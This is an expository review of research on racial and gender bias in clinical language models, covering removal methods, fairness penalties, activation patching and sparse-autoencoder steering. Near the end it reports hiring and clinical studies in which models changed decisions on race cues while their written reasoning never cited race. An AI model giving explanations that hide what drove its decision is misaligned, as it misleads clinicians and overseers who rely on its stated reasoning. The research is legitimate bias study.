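| Communities and Crime: AUC | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Communities and Crime: equalized-odds gap | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Full removal made predictions worse and errors more unequal in all three datasets. Removal within each outcome kept most of the accuracy, but in the crime data it left errors just as unequal as full removal did. Removal within each outcome can also make predicted risks less trustworthy. In the Adult data, the groups differed in how far predicted risks were from actual rates, and this difference rose from 0.02 to 0.15. If ill patients in one group tend to be sicker than those in the other, making the two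 groups' representations match hides that difference.

Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known removal methods leave much of the group information in place. They suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from this incomplete removal. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), for example, reports effectively removing sex and age from representations of CT scans while still predicting lung cancer well. But a simple model could still predict age from the altered representations with an average error of about 4.2 years.

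After full removal, an unchanged model's representations will stop matching across groups if an illness becomes more common in one group, or if the model moves to a hospital where that is already the case. Removal within each outcome still works after such a change if notes about ill patients and notes about healthy patients each look the same as before. The differences in note-writing between Boston and San Francisco suggest that they often may not.

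Checking whether the removal worked is also harder. He et al. tried to remove signs of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung, which often requires such a tube. After full removal, a classifier detected tubes less accurately than would be possible from the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the representations held no further information about tubes. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An alternative method that removes differences within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy in simple classifiers. The hospital-notes experiment would have been more informative if its probe had been tested within each diagnosis.

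Newer removal methods perform better on text. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, removed dialect from representations of tweets with little loss in predicting sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. In one comparison, a classifier could still predict dialect 12 or 13 percentage points better than guessing after the best older method was applied. To do this well, their method needs examples labelled for both dialect and the task. Its success also depends on the model. In a test on short biographies, removing gender reduced accuracy less with DeepSeek's representations than with BERT's.

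The tweet tasks had no built-in relationship with dialect, so Zhao and Gordon's limit did not constrain them. When Akbari and colleagues made 80 percent of the happy tweets African-American English and 80 percent of the sad ones Standard American English, removing dialect hurt sentiment prediction more. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which misrepresents the true relationship between dialect and the text. The formula from He and colleagues offers a second explanation. With that split, sentiment alone predicts dialect with an AUC of 0.80, so hiding dialect completely means losing much of the information about sentiment.

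### Cancer pathology reports

Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, examined 3.5 million pathology reports (descriptions of tissue under a microscope) on about 1.1 million patients from six US cancer registries. They trained a network to classify tumours and used it to turn each report into 400 numbers. They then trained two more classifiers on those numbers, one to identify which of 70 parts of the body the cancer started in and one to predict the patient's race.

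They listed the 50 most important numbers for each classifier and found 12 on both lists. Deleting those 12 and retraining the cancer classifier reduced its accuracy by 0.07 percent. They concluded that racial information had a negligible influence on the cancer predictions.

The overlap is larger than chance would predict. Two random lists of 50 from 400 would share about six numbers, and would share 12 or more only about 1 percent of the time. The shared numbers also accounted for 40 percent of total importance in the cancer classifier. The researchers put more emphasis on the shared numbers' small share of importance in the race classifier, 6.5 percent, but that figure is little evidence of how far the cancer predictions rely on numbers that also carry race.

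The race classifier was 84 percent accurate, no better than always answering "white", since 84.2 percent of the reports were about white patients. Its list of important numbers may therefore miss many that carry racial information. Shivanna and colleagues think that race is spread thinly across the representation. If so, deleting 12 numbers would leave most of the racial information in place. The small loss of accuracy shows that the cancer classifier can work without those 12, much as Adam and colleagues' race classifier still worked without its 50 most predictive words.

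Deleting the numbers barely changed results for the largest groups, but the smallest groups saw bigger changes:

| Recorded race | Test reports | Change in macro-F1 after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black and Asian | 444,000, 54,000 and 19,000 | at most 1.1 points for each |
| Native American | 2,800 | about +2.1 points |
| Other | 1,100 | about −6.5 points |

Macro-F1 gives every cancer site equal weight. The 1,100 reports average about 16 per site across 70 sites, so a few changed predictions about rare cancers can move the score by several points. Before the shared numbers were deleted, recall differed between racial groups by an average of about 0.52, and the deletion hardly changed that gap. Small samples probably explain part of it too. Shivanna and colleagues describe the deletion as a test of one route by which race could affect predictions, not as proof that the model is fair.

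The type of document could still explain why this experiment had a milder result than the one on hospital notes. Pathologists describe cells and tissue, and often name the organ. Nurses describe skin, family visits, language and behaviour, which all helped to predict race in Adam and colleagues' experiment. The difference may also come from training. Shivanna and colleagues trained their network only to classify tumours, which requires few other details, whereas BERT learns to predict any missing word. But the experiments also differ in patients, tasks and removal methods. Applying the same test to nursing notes and pathology reports about the same patients would show how much the type of document matters.

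### Evening out errors

Developers can leave race in the representation and instead penalise unequal errors during training. In general form, the loss is

ordinary error + penalty weight × gap in error rates between groups

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) applied a loss of this kind, inspired by equalized odds, to language models that predict race from clinical notes. Evening out errors in this task means training the model to recognise patients of every racial group equally well, which is the opposite of hiding race.

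*Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* reports that the penalty substantially narrowed the gaps in some transformers (the family of models that includes BERT), particularly where the gaps had been severe. In others, it reduced overall performance or made the model's behaviour unstable. UHN also reports that the fairness rules reduced bias in some models and accuracy in others.

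An invented example shows how such a penalty can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model labels 900 white and 100 Black patients, and training with the penalty makes it equally accurate for both groups:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White patients labelled correctly | 855 (95%) | 675 (75%) |
| Black patients labelled correctly | 40 (40%) | 75 (75%) |
| All patients labelled correctly | 89.5% | 75% |
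| Share of patients labelled Black who are Black | 47% | 25% |

The model now identifies nearly twice as many Black patients, but three quarters of the patients it labels Black are white. A hospital that used these labels to measure racial gaps in care would underestimate the gaps even more than before. Equal error rates are therefore not enough to make inferred race useful for finding disparities.

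Small groups may explain some of the instability. If 10 percent of patients are Black, a training batch of 32 contains about three Black patients, so one changed answer moves their measured error rate by about 33 percentage points. The penalty may then push the model one way in one batch and the opposite way in the next. Training with larger batches, or with more Black patients in each batch, would test this explanation.

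The benefits can be more consistent for other kinds of prediction. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* tested three methods, including adversarial debiasing, and all three reduced racial gaps but slightly lowered accuracy. In one type of heart failure, the models missed bad outcomes about 22 percent less often for Black than for white patients, and in another they missed them about 22 percent more often for Hispanic than for white patients. A correction for one type could therefore be wrong for the other.

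In Abulibdeh and colleagues' study, gaps remained between groups defined by race, sex and age together, even where the penalty helped. The author's essay reports that the small size of some groups could not fully explain these gaps, and that the way clinicians wrote their notes also mattered. If clinicians record less about some patients, a penalty cannot supply the missing details. It may equalise errors partly by making predictions worse for patients whose notes are more complete.

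## Locating patient race inside a language model by swapping activations

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to find where a model stores information about race, whereas adversaries and fairness penalties act on the whole model. They copied activations from a sentence stating a patient's gender or race into a model that was writing about another patient, and checked whether that patient's gender or race changed. Most of their experiments used OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from 2024 whose weights and training data are public. Changing activations at one layer switched the patient's gender in every case the model wrote. Race was harder to change, and the result depended heavily on which race they tried to insert.

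### How activation patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, gives an example with three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
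2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the first run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer. If it still produces "Rome", the information that separates the two answers must be somewhere else. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where the swap changes the answer. Unlike the sign-flipping that Hu and colleagues used, patching inserts values that the model has computed, unless researchers scale them up.

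Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo for vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients with a given condition. They saved activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" and swapped only the output of a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block of neurons that adds its result to the residual stream. Earlier research had found that MLPs attach related facts to a word, so an MLP seemed a likely place for a model to link a disease with a typical patient.

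They measured each swap with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p* − p) ÷ (1 − p)

p is the probability of "Male" before the swap, and p* is the probability after it. The researchers told the model to start its answer with "Gender:" so that they could read each probability from a single token. If p is 0.04 and p* is 0.52, the probability rose by 0.48 out of a possible 0.96, so the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the model is certain to write "Male" after the swap, 0 means no change, and a negative score means "Male" became less likely.

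The score is the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the swap covered, so it doesn't show how large the change was. For example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 scores 0.5, although it is only 10 percentage points.

### Gender in one layer

OLMo wrote about women in 94 percent of its vignettes for multiple sclerosis and 98 percent for sarcoidosis, a disease that causes small lumps of inflamed tissue, often in the lungs. In US studies, women make up about 76 percent of multiple sclerosis patients and 64 percent of sarcoidosis patients. The rewrite score was highest at the last token of the disease's name, in layer 18 of 32. When the team patched only there and multiplied the copied activation by two or more, every vignette was about a man.

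The patched text stayed fluent. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a second model predicts the text less well. A perplexity of 3.5 means that, on average, the second model predicted each token as well as if it were choosing among 3.5 equally likely ones. Patched vignettes averaged between about 3 and 4, compared with 15.5 for vignettes that the team had deliberately damaged with a bad patch. But perplexity does not show whether the patch also changed the patient's age or medical history, and the team did not count such changes.

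A second experiment avoided gendered words. The team took the activation for "prostate" from a request for a vignette about prostate cancer and patched it into the same request about multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis. When scaled up, this activation also made every patient male. An activation from preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women in colon cancer vignettes from 8 to 96 percent without scaling. The "prostate" activation also had an effect outside clinical vignettes, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about workers such as nurses and secretaries.

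Gender was also easy to change in three other models, although the best layer to patch differed. A scaled patch made all of Llama-3.1-8B's multiple sclerosis patients male, along with 96 percent of OLMo-2-32B's and 85 percent of Gemma-2-9B's. In Llama, Ahsan and colleagues patched layer 5 of 32, which is early in the model. The first version of their paper, which covered only OLMo-7B, placed gender in "middle MLP layers", but the later version drops the word "middle".

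### How far the vignettes were from real patients

For race, the team chose two conditions that OLMo associated with particular groups. In its vignettes, 69 percent of sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74 percent of hepatitis B patients were Asian. An earlier study found similar exaggerations in GPT-4.

OLMo's sarcoidosis figure is clearly distorted, since it is nearly double the actual Black share of US adults with the disease, which Ahsan and colleagues put at 37.6 percent. *Sarcoidosis in America Analysis Based on Health Care Use* (Baughman, Field and colleagues, 2016) reported 141.4 cases per 100,000 Black adults and 49.8 per 100,000 white adults. Black adults are nearly three times as likely as white adults to have the disease, but the US has about five times as many white adults, so most patients are not Black.

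The hepatitis B comparison is wrong. Ahsan and colleagues write that 21.1 percent of US adults with hepatitis B are Asian, which would mean that OLMo more than tripled the true share. But in their source, *Prevalence and Trends in Hepatitis B Virus Infection in the United States* (Kruszon-Moran, Paulose-Ram and colleagues, 2020), 21.1 percent is the share of Asian adults who have ever been infected. Asian people make up more than 60 percent of Americans living with the disease, according to the CDC's *Know Hepatitis B* campaign, and 58 percent of diagnosed chronic cases, according to *The Role of Social Ties and Social Support*.

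OLMo's 74 percent is therefore too high by roughly 15 percentage points, not 53. The gap would be larger if people who have recovered were counted. Asian Americans are about 6 percent of the population, and 6 percent of 21.1 percent is about 1.3 percent, so they would make up about 29 percent of the 4.3 percent of adults ever infected. But a vignette about a patient "presenting with" hepatitis B most naturally describes a current infection.

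### Race in several layers

The rewrite scores for race showed that patching had an effect in two regions, around layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. The team then tried to replace the over-represented race with each of three others, generating 1,000 vignettes for each setting. In some settings they patched one layer and multiplied the copied activation by 1, 2 or 5. In others they patched a window of neighbouring layers, extending up to five layers in each direction, without scaling.

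The table gives the share of vignettes about the intended race. Each patching column shows the best of six settings.

| Condition | Race inserted | Before | Best single layer | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Black | 2% | 88% | 73% |
| Hepatitis B | White | 10% | 54% | 61% |
| Hepatitis B | Hispanic | 1% | 99% | 98% |
| Sarcoidosis | Asian | 6% | 92% | 84% |
| Sarcoidosis | White | 13% | 61% | 70% |
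| Sarcoidosis | Hispanic | 3% | 96% | 98% |

Patching a single layer worked about as well as patching a window of several, with an average of 82 percent against 81. These figures don't support the reason Ahsan and colleagues give for concluding that race is more dispersed than gender, which is that patching several layers worked better. Windows did have an advantage around layer 19, but for hepatitis B it came entirely from the Hispanic group. The widest window there raised the Hispanic share to 97 percent, from a single-layer best of 12 percent. It did worse than a single layer for the other two groups, lowering the Black share from 49 to 36 percent and the white share from 54 to 33.

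Patching more layers could undo most of the effect. In hepatitis B vignettes, patching layer 4 alone made 98 percent of patients Hispanic. Patching layers 3, 4 and 5 together made only 20 percent Hispanic, while the widest window brought the figure back to 97. The Black share followed the same pattern, at 72, 8 and 73 percent. With 1,000 vignettes per setting, sampling error is at most about 3 points, too small to explain these swings. If each layer simply held part of the information about race, patching more of them should not have made the swap less effective. The copied activations must interact in some way that the experiment does not explain.

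The best evidence for a distributed representation is that patching either region can change the patient's race in the model's output. But the two regions may not store race separately, because whatever a patch adds at layer 4 passes through every later layer, including layer 19.

Results differed most consistently by the race the team inserted. Whatever the disease, Hispanic patients were easy to produce and white patients were hard. One possible reason is that text rarely mentions that someone is white, so the model may represent it only weakly. This fits Hu and colleagues' results. When they trained probes on direct mentions of race, the directions for white patients contained no recognisable racial words in two of three models.

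The other models also differed in how readily race changed. These are averages over the three inserted races:

| Model and condition | One layer | One layer, scaled | Window | Layers in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hepatitis B | 16% | 66% | 96% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, sarcoidosis | 23% | 24% | 91% | 3 |
| OLMo-2-32B, hepatitis B | 26% | 24% | 78% | 11 |
| OLMo-2-32B, sarcoidosis | 6% | 8% | 76% | 11 |

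Swapping activations in several neighbouring layers at once helped a great deal here. In Gemma, swapping three layers changed race in 91 percent of vignettes, about as often as the team had managed to change gender. The difference between localized gender and distributed race is therefore one of degree, and its size depends on the model.

The result also depends on the measure. The map of rewrite scores for hepatitis B in OLMo-7B uses a colour scale that ends at about 0.15. But applying the rewrite formula to the vignettes gives the unscaled patch at layer 4 a score of about 0.58, averaged over the three races. One difference is that the map came from prompts that forced the answer to start with "Race:". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or method can change the conclusions of a patching experiment, and these results may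 be an example.

A successful swap also doesn't make the vignettes more accurate. After the most effective patch, almost all of OLMo's hepatitis B patients were Hispanic, which is further from reality than the original 74 percent Asian. To correct the distortion, a developer would have to tune the patch for each disease until each group's share matched its share of real patients.

### Depression risk

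The team next tested whether inserting a race activation would change OLMo's answers about real patients. From MIMIC-IV, they took 1,000 hospital-course summaries (the part of a discharge note that recounts the stay) for women, all of which mentioned anxiety but not depression. They asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression, running every summary once with an activation from "The patient is Black." and once with one from "The patient is White."

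For the real summaries, the researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 20, at the last token before the answer, and doubled the copied activation. They chose these settings on 100 other summaries. They did not patch the locations identified with the vignettes because a real summary mentions many conditions, so no single disease name was an obvious target. The depression test therefore measures the effect of inserting race just before the model answers, not whether the MLP activations found earlier affect clinical predictions.

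OLMo predicted a risk of depression for about 80 more women per 1,000 with the "Black" activation than with the "White" one, a difference of 8.25 percentage points. That would matter if a hospital used these predictions to decide whom to screen. The corresponding difference for gender was 3.5 points, with women rated at higher risk.

The racial difference is much less certain than its size suggests. It is an average over four wordings of the question, with a spread of plus or minus 5.8 points. If this is the standard deviation across the four wordings, a 95 percent interval for the average runs from about −1 to 17.5 points, which just includes zero. The large number of summaries does little to reduce this uncertainty, which comes mainly from the wording. If changing the patch altered the answer for a fifth of the summaries, for example, the margin of error from the choice of summaries would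 be less than 3 points. Testing forty wordings would therefore have reduced the uncertainty more than adding another 1,000 summaries.

When the team wrote "Black" or "white" in the prompt, the difference was 4.3 points in the same direction, which supports the patching result with ordinary text. Ahsan and colleagues had used patching partly because other research suggested that models can have implicit biases that explicit prompts fail to reveal. The larger patched difference does not establish such a hidden bias, because 4.3 lies well within the interval around 8.25. The comparison also mixes several changes, since the team tested the written version with one wording instead of four, and the patched version inserted race at double strength immediately before the answer.

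Doubling any activation at that position may disturb the model and make it more likely to answer "yes". Comparing two patched runs, rather than a patched run with an unpatched one, mostly cancels out this effect and leaves the difference between the activations for "Black" and "White". Some of that difference may have nothing to do with race, since "black" also occurs in phrases such as "a black mood". Repeating the test with "African American" and "Caucasian" would show whether these other meanings affect the results for depression.

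The team checked whether the patch had worked by asking OLMo to state the patient's ethnicity in two of the four wordings. OLMo named the inserted race in 79 percent of answers for Black patients and 76 percent for white patients. The team also reports 100 percent success under a looser rule, which counts any answer that doesn't name the opposite race, including answers that name no race. If the patch failed in about a fifth of cases, the average difference may understate its effect where it worked.

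The test shows that OLMo gave different answers for the same summary, but not which answer was right. The team had no later diagnoses to compare with the predictions, so OLMo might have overestimated the risk for Black patients, underestimated it for white patients, or both.

### One diagnostic case

In the second clinical test, OLMo ranked possible diagnoses for a teaching case from most to least likely. The patient was 54, had a narrowed heart valve, fever and worsening breathlessness, and had recently travelled to South America. The team patched in "Black" or "White" as before, generated 500 lists, and compared where the correct diagnosis ranked.

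The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.08 ranks between Black and white patients, about the same as moving it one place in one list out of 12. A doctor reading the list would be unlikely to act differently as a result. The difference for gender, tested on another case, was 0.24 ranks.

The racial difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but this is weak evidence of how OLMo treats Black patients in general. All 500 lists are answers to the same case, so the p-value reflects only the randomness in the model's answers to that case. With enough lists, almost any nonzero difference would become significant. A different case could show a larger effect, no effect or one in the opposite direction. Generating ten lists for each of fifty cases would also have produced 500 lists, and it would have allowed a conclusion about more than one patient.

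### What a successful patch proves

If copying an activation changes the model's answer, that activation was sufficient to change it in that prompt. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the activation to produce its answer.

The two prompts in the landmark example differ only in the landmark, whereas "The patient is Male" and a request for a multiple sclerosis vignette differ in almost every word. Patching replaces the MLP's output for "sclerosis" with its output for "Male", which inserts gender but also removes whatever that layer was adding about the disease. The prostate cancer experiment is more convincing because only the disease changed. The team ran no equivalent test for race.

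Scaling activations can also push them outside the range they take in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. They call the shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it switches on pathways that would otherwise stay inactive.

An invented example shows how this could affect the depression test. Suppose no ordinary text pushes a certain activation above 1, and a neuron in a later layer switches on only when that activation exceeds 1.5. If the activation for "Black" is 0.9, copying it unchanged leaves the neuron off, but doubling it to 1.8 switches the neuron on. The answer might then change because of a neuron that no patient's note could switch on.

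The fluent vignettes don't rule this out, since a model can produce normal text through abnormal internal computation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a method can't be checked against known answers. Grant and colleagues reduce the risk with a training method that keeps altered activations closer to normal ones.

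This objection applies less to some of Ahsan and colleagues' results. The preeclampsia patch and the one that made 98 percent of hepatitis B patients Hispanic needed no scaling, although even an unscaled activation can be unusual in its new position. Both clinical tests, however, used doubled activations. For depression, the difference found with written race suggests that scaling alone does not explain the direction of the effect, though it might explain the extra 4 points.

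Finding where a model represents a trait may not reveal where the model uses that trait. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested this in Mistral-7B with survey answers instead of medical notes. It compared how the model internally arranged demographic groups with real differences in their opinions, then intervened on the activations. The clearest causal effect was for one of the traits whose groups the model had arranged least accurately. No effect survived correction for multiple tests for the trait with the most accurate arrangement. The results for race were weak and changed with the prompt's wording.

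A better test for race in clinical notes would start with pairs of summaries that differ in one natural detail, such as whether the interpreter speaks Haitian Creole or Russian. Copying activations from one summary to the other at normal strength would show whether that detail can change the depression prediction, and at which layers. Researchers could then replace the same activations with their average over many patients. If the difference between the two predictions disappeared, the model would have been relying on those activations when it processed the notes.

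## Sparse autoencoders and the link between race and stigma in Gemma 2

Copying activations from "The patient is Black." into another prompt may also insert information other than race. Ahsan, who led the copying experiments, and Wallace tried to isolate race more precisely in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a model's representation into thousands of parts called features. They studied two sizes of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model family that Google released in 2024. In both, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black also responded to mentions of gunshot wounds. Strengthening this feature made the models much more likely to rate patients as at risk of becoming belligerent. Switching it off did little to reduce racial bias in realistic tasks.

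### Splitting a representation into features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain how a sparse autoencoder deals with this. An encoder turns the representation into a much longer list of activations, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's fixed direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original. In a common version, training minimises

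reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

where λ sets how strongly training favours using few features.

Suppose a representation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the representation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is lower for the third direction alone because only one feature is active. If that feature is active mostly in sentences about dialysis, researchers label it "dialysis".

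Ahsan and Wallace used ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, attached to a middle layer of each model (layer 12 of 26 in the 2B model, which has about 2 billion parameters, and layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model). The features' existing labels were based on general text and could be misleading. In hospital notes, one feature labelled "vehicle maintenance" responded to heart valve replacements, and one labelled "highway development" responded to the word "bypass". The researchers therefore had another language model write new descriptions, using ten passages from the notes that strongly activated a feature and ten that did not.

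### The feature that best predicted race

The researchers took one MIMIC-III discharge summary per patient, for adults who had reported their race as Black or white. For each summary, they recorded each feature's highest activation across all tokens. They trained a probe to predict race from these values, using a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, and picked the feature with the largest weight. In both models, that feature's description was the term "African-American", and they called it the "Black latent". On its own, this feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

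Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race, which is probably too few to explain those scores. Suppose 10 percent of the patients were Black and clinicians mentioned race 2.3 times as often for them as for white patients, as they did in UCSF's intensive care units. About 9 percent of Black patients' summaries would mention race. A feature that responded to every one of those summaries and to no others would have an AUC of only 0.54. Explicit mentions could account for an AUC of 0.72 only if nearly all of them were in Black patients' summaries. The rest of the signal presumably comes from proxies, as it did for the classifiers that predicted race from redacted nursing notes.

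The passages that activated the feature most strongly fall into three groups:

| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Black identity | "African-American female", "black female" | the same |
| Conditions more common in Black patients | high blood pressure in pregnancy, preterm labour | fibroids |
| Stigmatised subjects | gunshot wounds, cocaine use, a son in prison | gunshot wounds |

Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model from OpenAI. It responded to "African-American" and "black female", as well as to mentions of cocaine abuse and of a patient who had been in jail for armed robbery. They had not trained any of these models on the hospital's notes, so the association probably comes from the models' original training text.

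About ten passages per model can show that such associations exist, but not how much they contribute to the feature's overall activity. The surrounding text could also explain some of them. A token's representation contains information from earlier in the note, so "gunshot" might activate the feature partly because the patient had already been described as African-American. Putting "gunshot wounds" into otherwise identical notes about Black and white patients would test this.

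Predicting race does not require a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler ones. The advantage of autoencoder features is that people can read the passages that activate them. *Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Here, the autoencoder revealed the link between race and gunshot wounds, which an ordinary probe's AUC would not have shown.

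### Steering towards "Black"

To test whether the feature affects the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace used steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. They followed Arad and colleagues' formula:

new activation = old activation + α × largest activation of any feature

They applied this only to the chosen feature. The decoder then turned the full list of activations back into a representation. In the earlier example, the activations are 0, 0 and 5. Steering the first feature with α = 0.2 adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to its activation, which moves the representation from (3, 4) to (4, 4).

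The models read 500 hospital-course summaries from MIMIC-IV. For each one, the prompt asked for the patient's race, then whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, then the reasoning. The researchers chose this question because the feature had responded to passages about violence. They repeated the test with a feature for white patients:

| Model | Feature | Layer | α | Change in share of "Yes" answers | Outputs naming the intended race |
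|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Black | 12 | 0.03 | +51 points | 100% |
| 2B | White | 19 | 0.03 | −1 | 80% |
| 9B | Black | 20 | 0.06 | +80 | 78% |
| 9B | White | 31 | 0.9 | +9 | 100% |

A rise of 80 points means that the steered 9B model judged at least 80 percent of these patients to be at risk of belligerence. Only 78 percent of outputs described the patient as Black, so some answers changed to "Yes" without the output describing the patient that way.

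The comparison with white patients is uneven. In the middle layers, the researchers found only "white" features that also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so they used later layers. That left about half as many layers in which the change could affect the answer. Arad and colleagues found that features in later layers of Gemma 2 tend to drive the words a model produces. The white feature may therefore have made the models write "white" without greatly changing how they assessed the patient. Steering the features for both races at the same layer would be a fairer test, if a suitable white feature exists there.

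A bigger problem is that the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and, in the 2B model, to imprisonment, although the abstract describes the experiment as manipulating "only patient race". Strengthening the feature may suggest violence directly, whatever race the model assigns to the patient. This would still be troubling, because the model would be using one feature for both race and violence, but it would not show that a model reading "African-American" in a note would reach the same judgement. The researchers could have checked this by writing the patient's race into the same summaries and asking about belligerence again.

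### Choosing the steering strength

The size of the effect also depends on α. The researchers tried values between 0.01 and 5 on 100 other summaries, and scored each by

share of "Yes" answers ÷ perplexity

Dividing by perplexity avoids strengths that produce nonsense, but the rule also favours strengths that produce more "Yes" answers, which is the result the experiment was meant to measure. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

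| α | "Yes" answers | Outputs naming the patient as Black | Perplexity | "Yes" share ÷ perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 95% | 4 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 100% | 5 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 100% | 15 | 6% |

If the model answers "Yes" for 10 percent of patients without steering, the strength under this rule is 0.03 and the reported increase is 50 percentage points. Using the weakest strength at which 95 percent of outputs identified the patient as Black would instead give a strength of 0.01 and a reported increase of 10 points.

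Choosing α on separate summaries keeps the researchers from fitting it to chance differences in the 500 test summaries, but it does not remove this bias toward "Yes". Arad and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by choosing the strength based on how often words for the intended concept appeared in the text. For race, the equivalent would be how often the output described the patient as Black.

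The 51- and 80-point figures are therefore closer to the largest effect the feature can have while the text stays fluent than to the effect of a patient's race. The contrast between the Black and white features is harder to dismiss. If the researchers used the same rule for both, that rule also favoured "Yes" answers for white patients, yet the share of "Yes" answers rose by only 9 points in one model and not at all in the other.

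### Explanations that leave out race

After steering, Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' written reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the 2B model answered "No" before steering because nothing in the note suggested a risk. After steering, it answered "Yes", citing the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A doctor who read only that explanation could not tell that an intervention on a race-related feature had changed the answer.

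The prompt makes this weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. The models had to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not have led to the answer. They also had to state the patient's race at the start, which made a second mention less necessary. If steering worked by suggesting violence, race may not have been the real reason for the answer.

Studies of hiring provide stronger evidence because they changed the input without altering the model's activations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never cited either trait as a factor.

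Models do sometimes cite race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They called a bias unverbalised if the model cited the trait as a consideration in at most 30 percent of the answers where changing the trait had changed the decision. Repeating the trait from the application did not count as citing it. In one hiring test that varied the candidate's race, six of the seven models cited race too often to meet this definition. When only the racial association of the name changed, four models favoured Black candidates by about 3 percentage points and usually did not cite race. Models may therefore be less likely to cite race when the cue is indirect, as it usually is in clinical notes.

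### Switching the feature off

If the feature causes bias, setting its activation to zero should reduce it. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on vignettes, generating 500 for each condition. They compared it with adding an instruction to avoid demographics that "solely reflect stereotypes". The table gives the share of vignettes about Black patients:

| Condition | Model | Before | With the instruction | With the feature off |
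|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature lowered the share by an average of 34 percentage points, about twice as much as the instruction did. Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better, but they do not say what share of real patients with each condition are Black.

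The next tasks were more realistic. The models read hospital-course summaries and judged whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy or fibroids. The researchers made two versions of each summary, one with "African-American" written in and one with the patient described as white. They also used 100 pairs of cases from Q-Pain, a set of scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. The racial gap is the difference between the two versions in

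score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A logit is the raw number a model gives a token before converting the numbers to probabilities. The score is therefore the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", and a gap in scores can be converted to an odds ratio. The last column shows how much the score changed when the researchers switched off all the race-related features they had identified, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B:

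| Task | Model | Racial gap | Odds of "Yes", Black against white | Change in score with features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 1.67 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant before any intervention. With the largest gap, a case with a 50 percent chance of "Yes" for a white patient would have a 62 percent chance for a Black patient. For pain medication, the 2B model favoured Black patients and the 9B model favoured white patients, although both belong to the same family and were given the same cases. A hospital that tested only one size could not assume that the other had the same bias.

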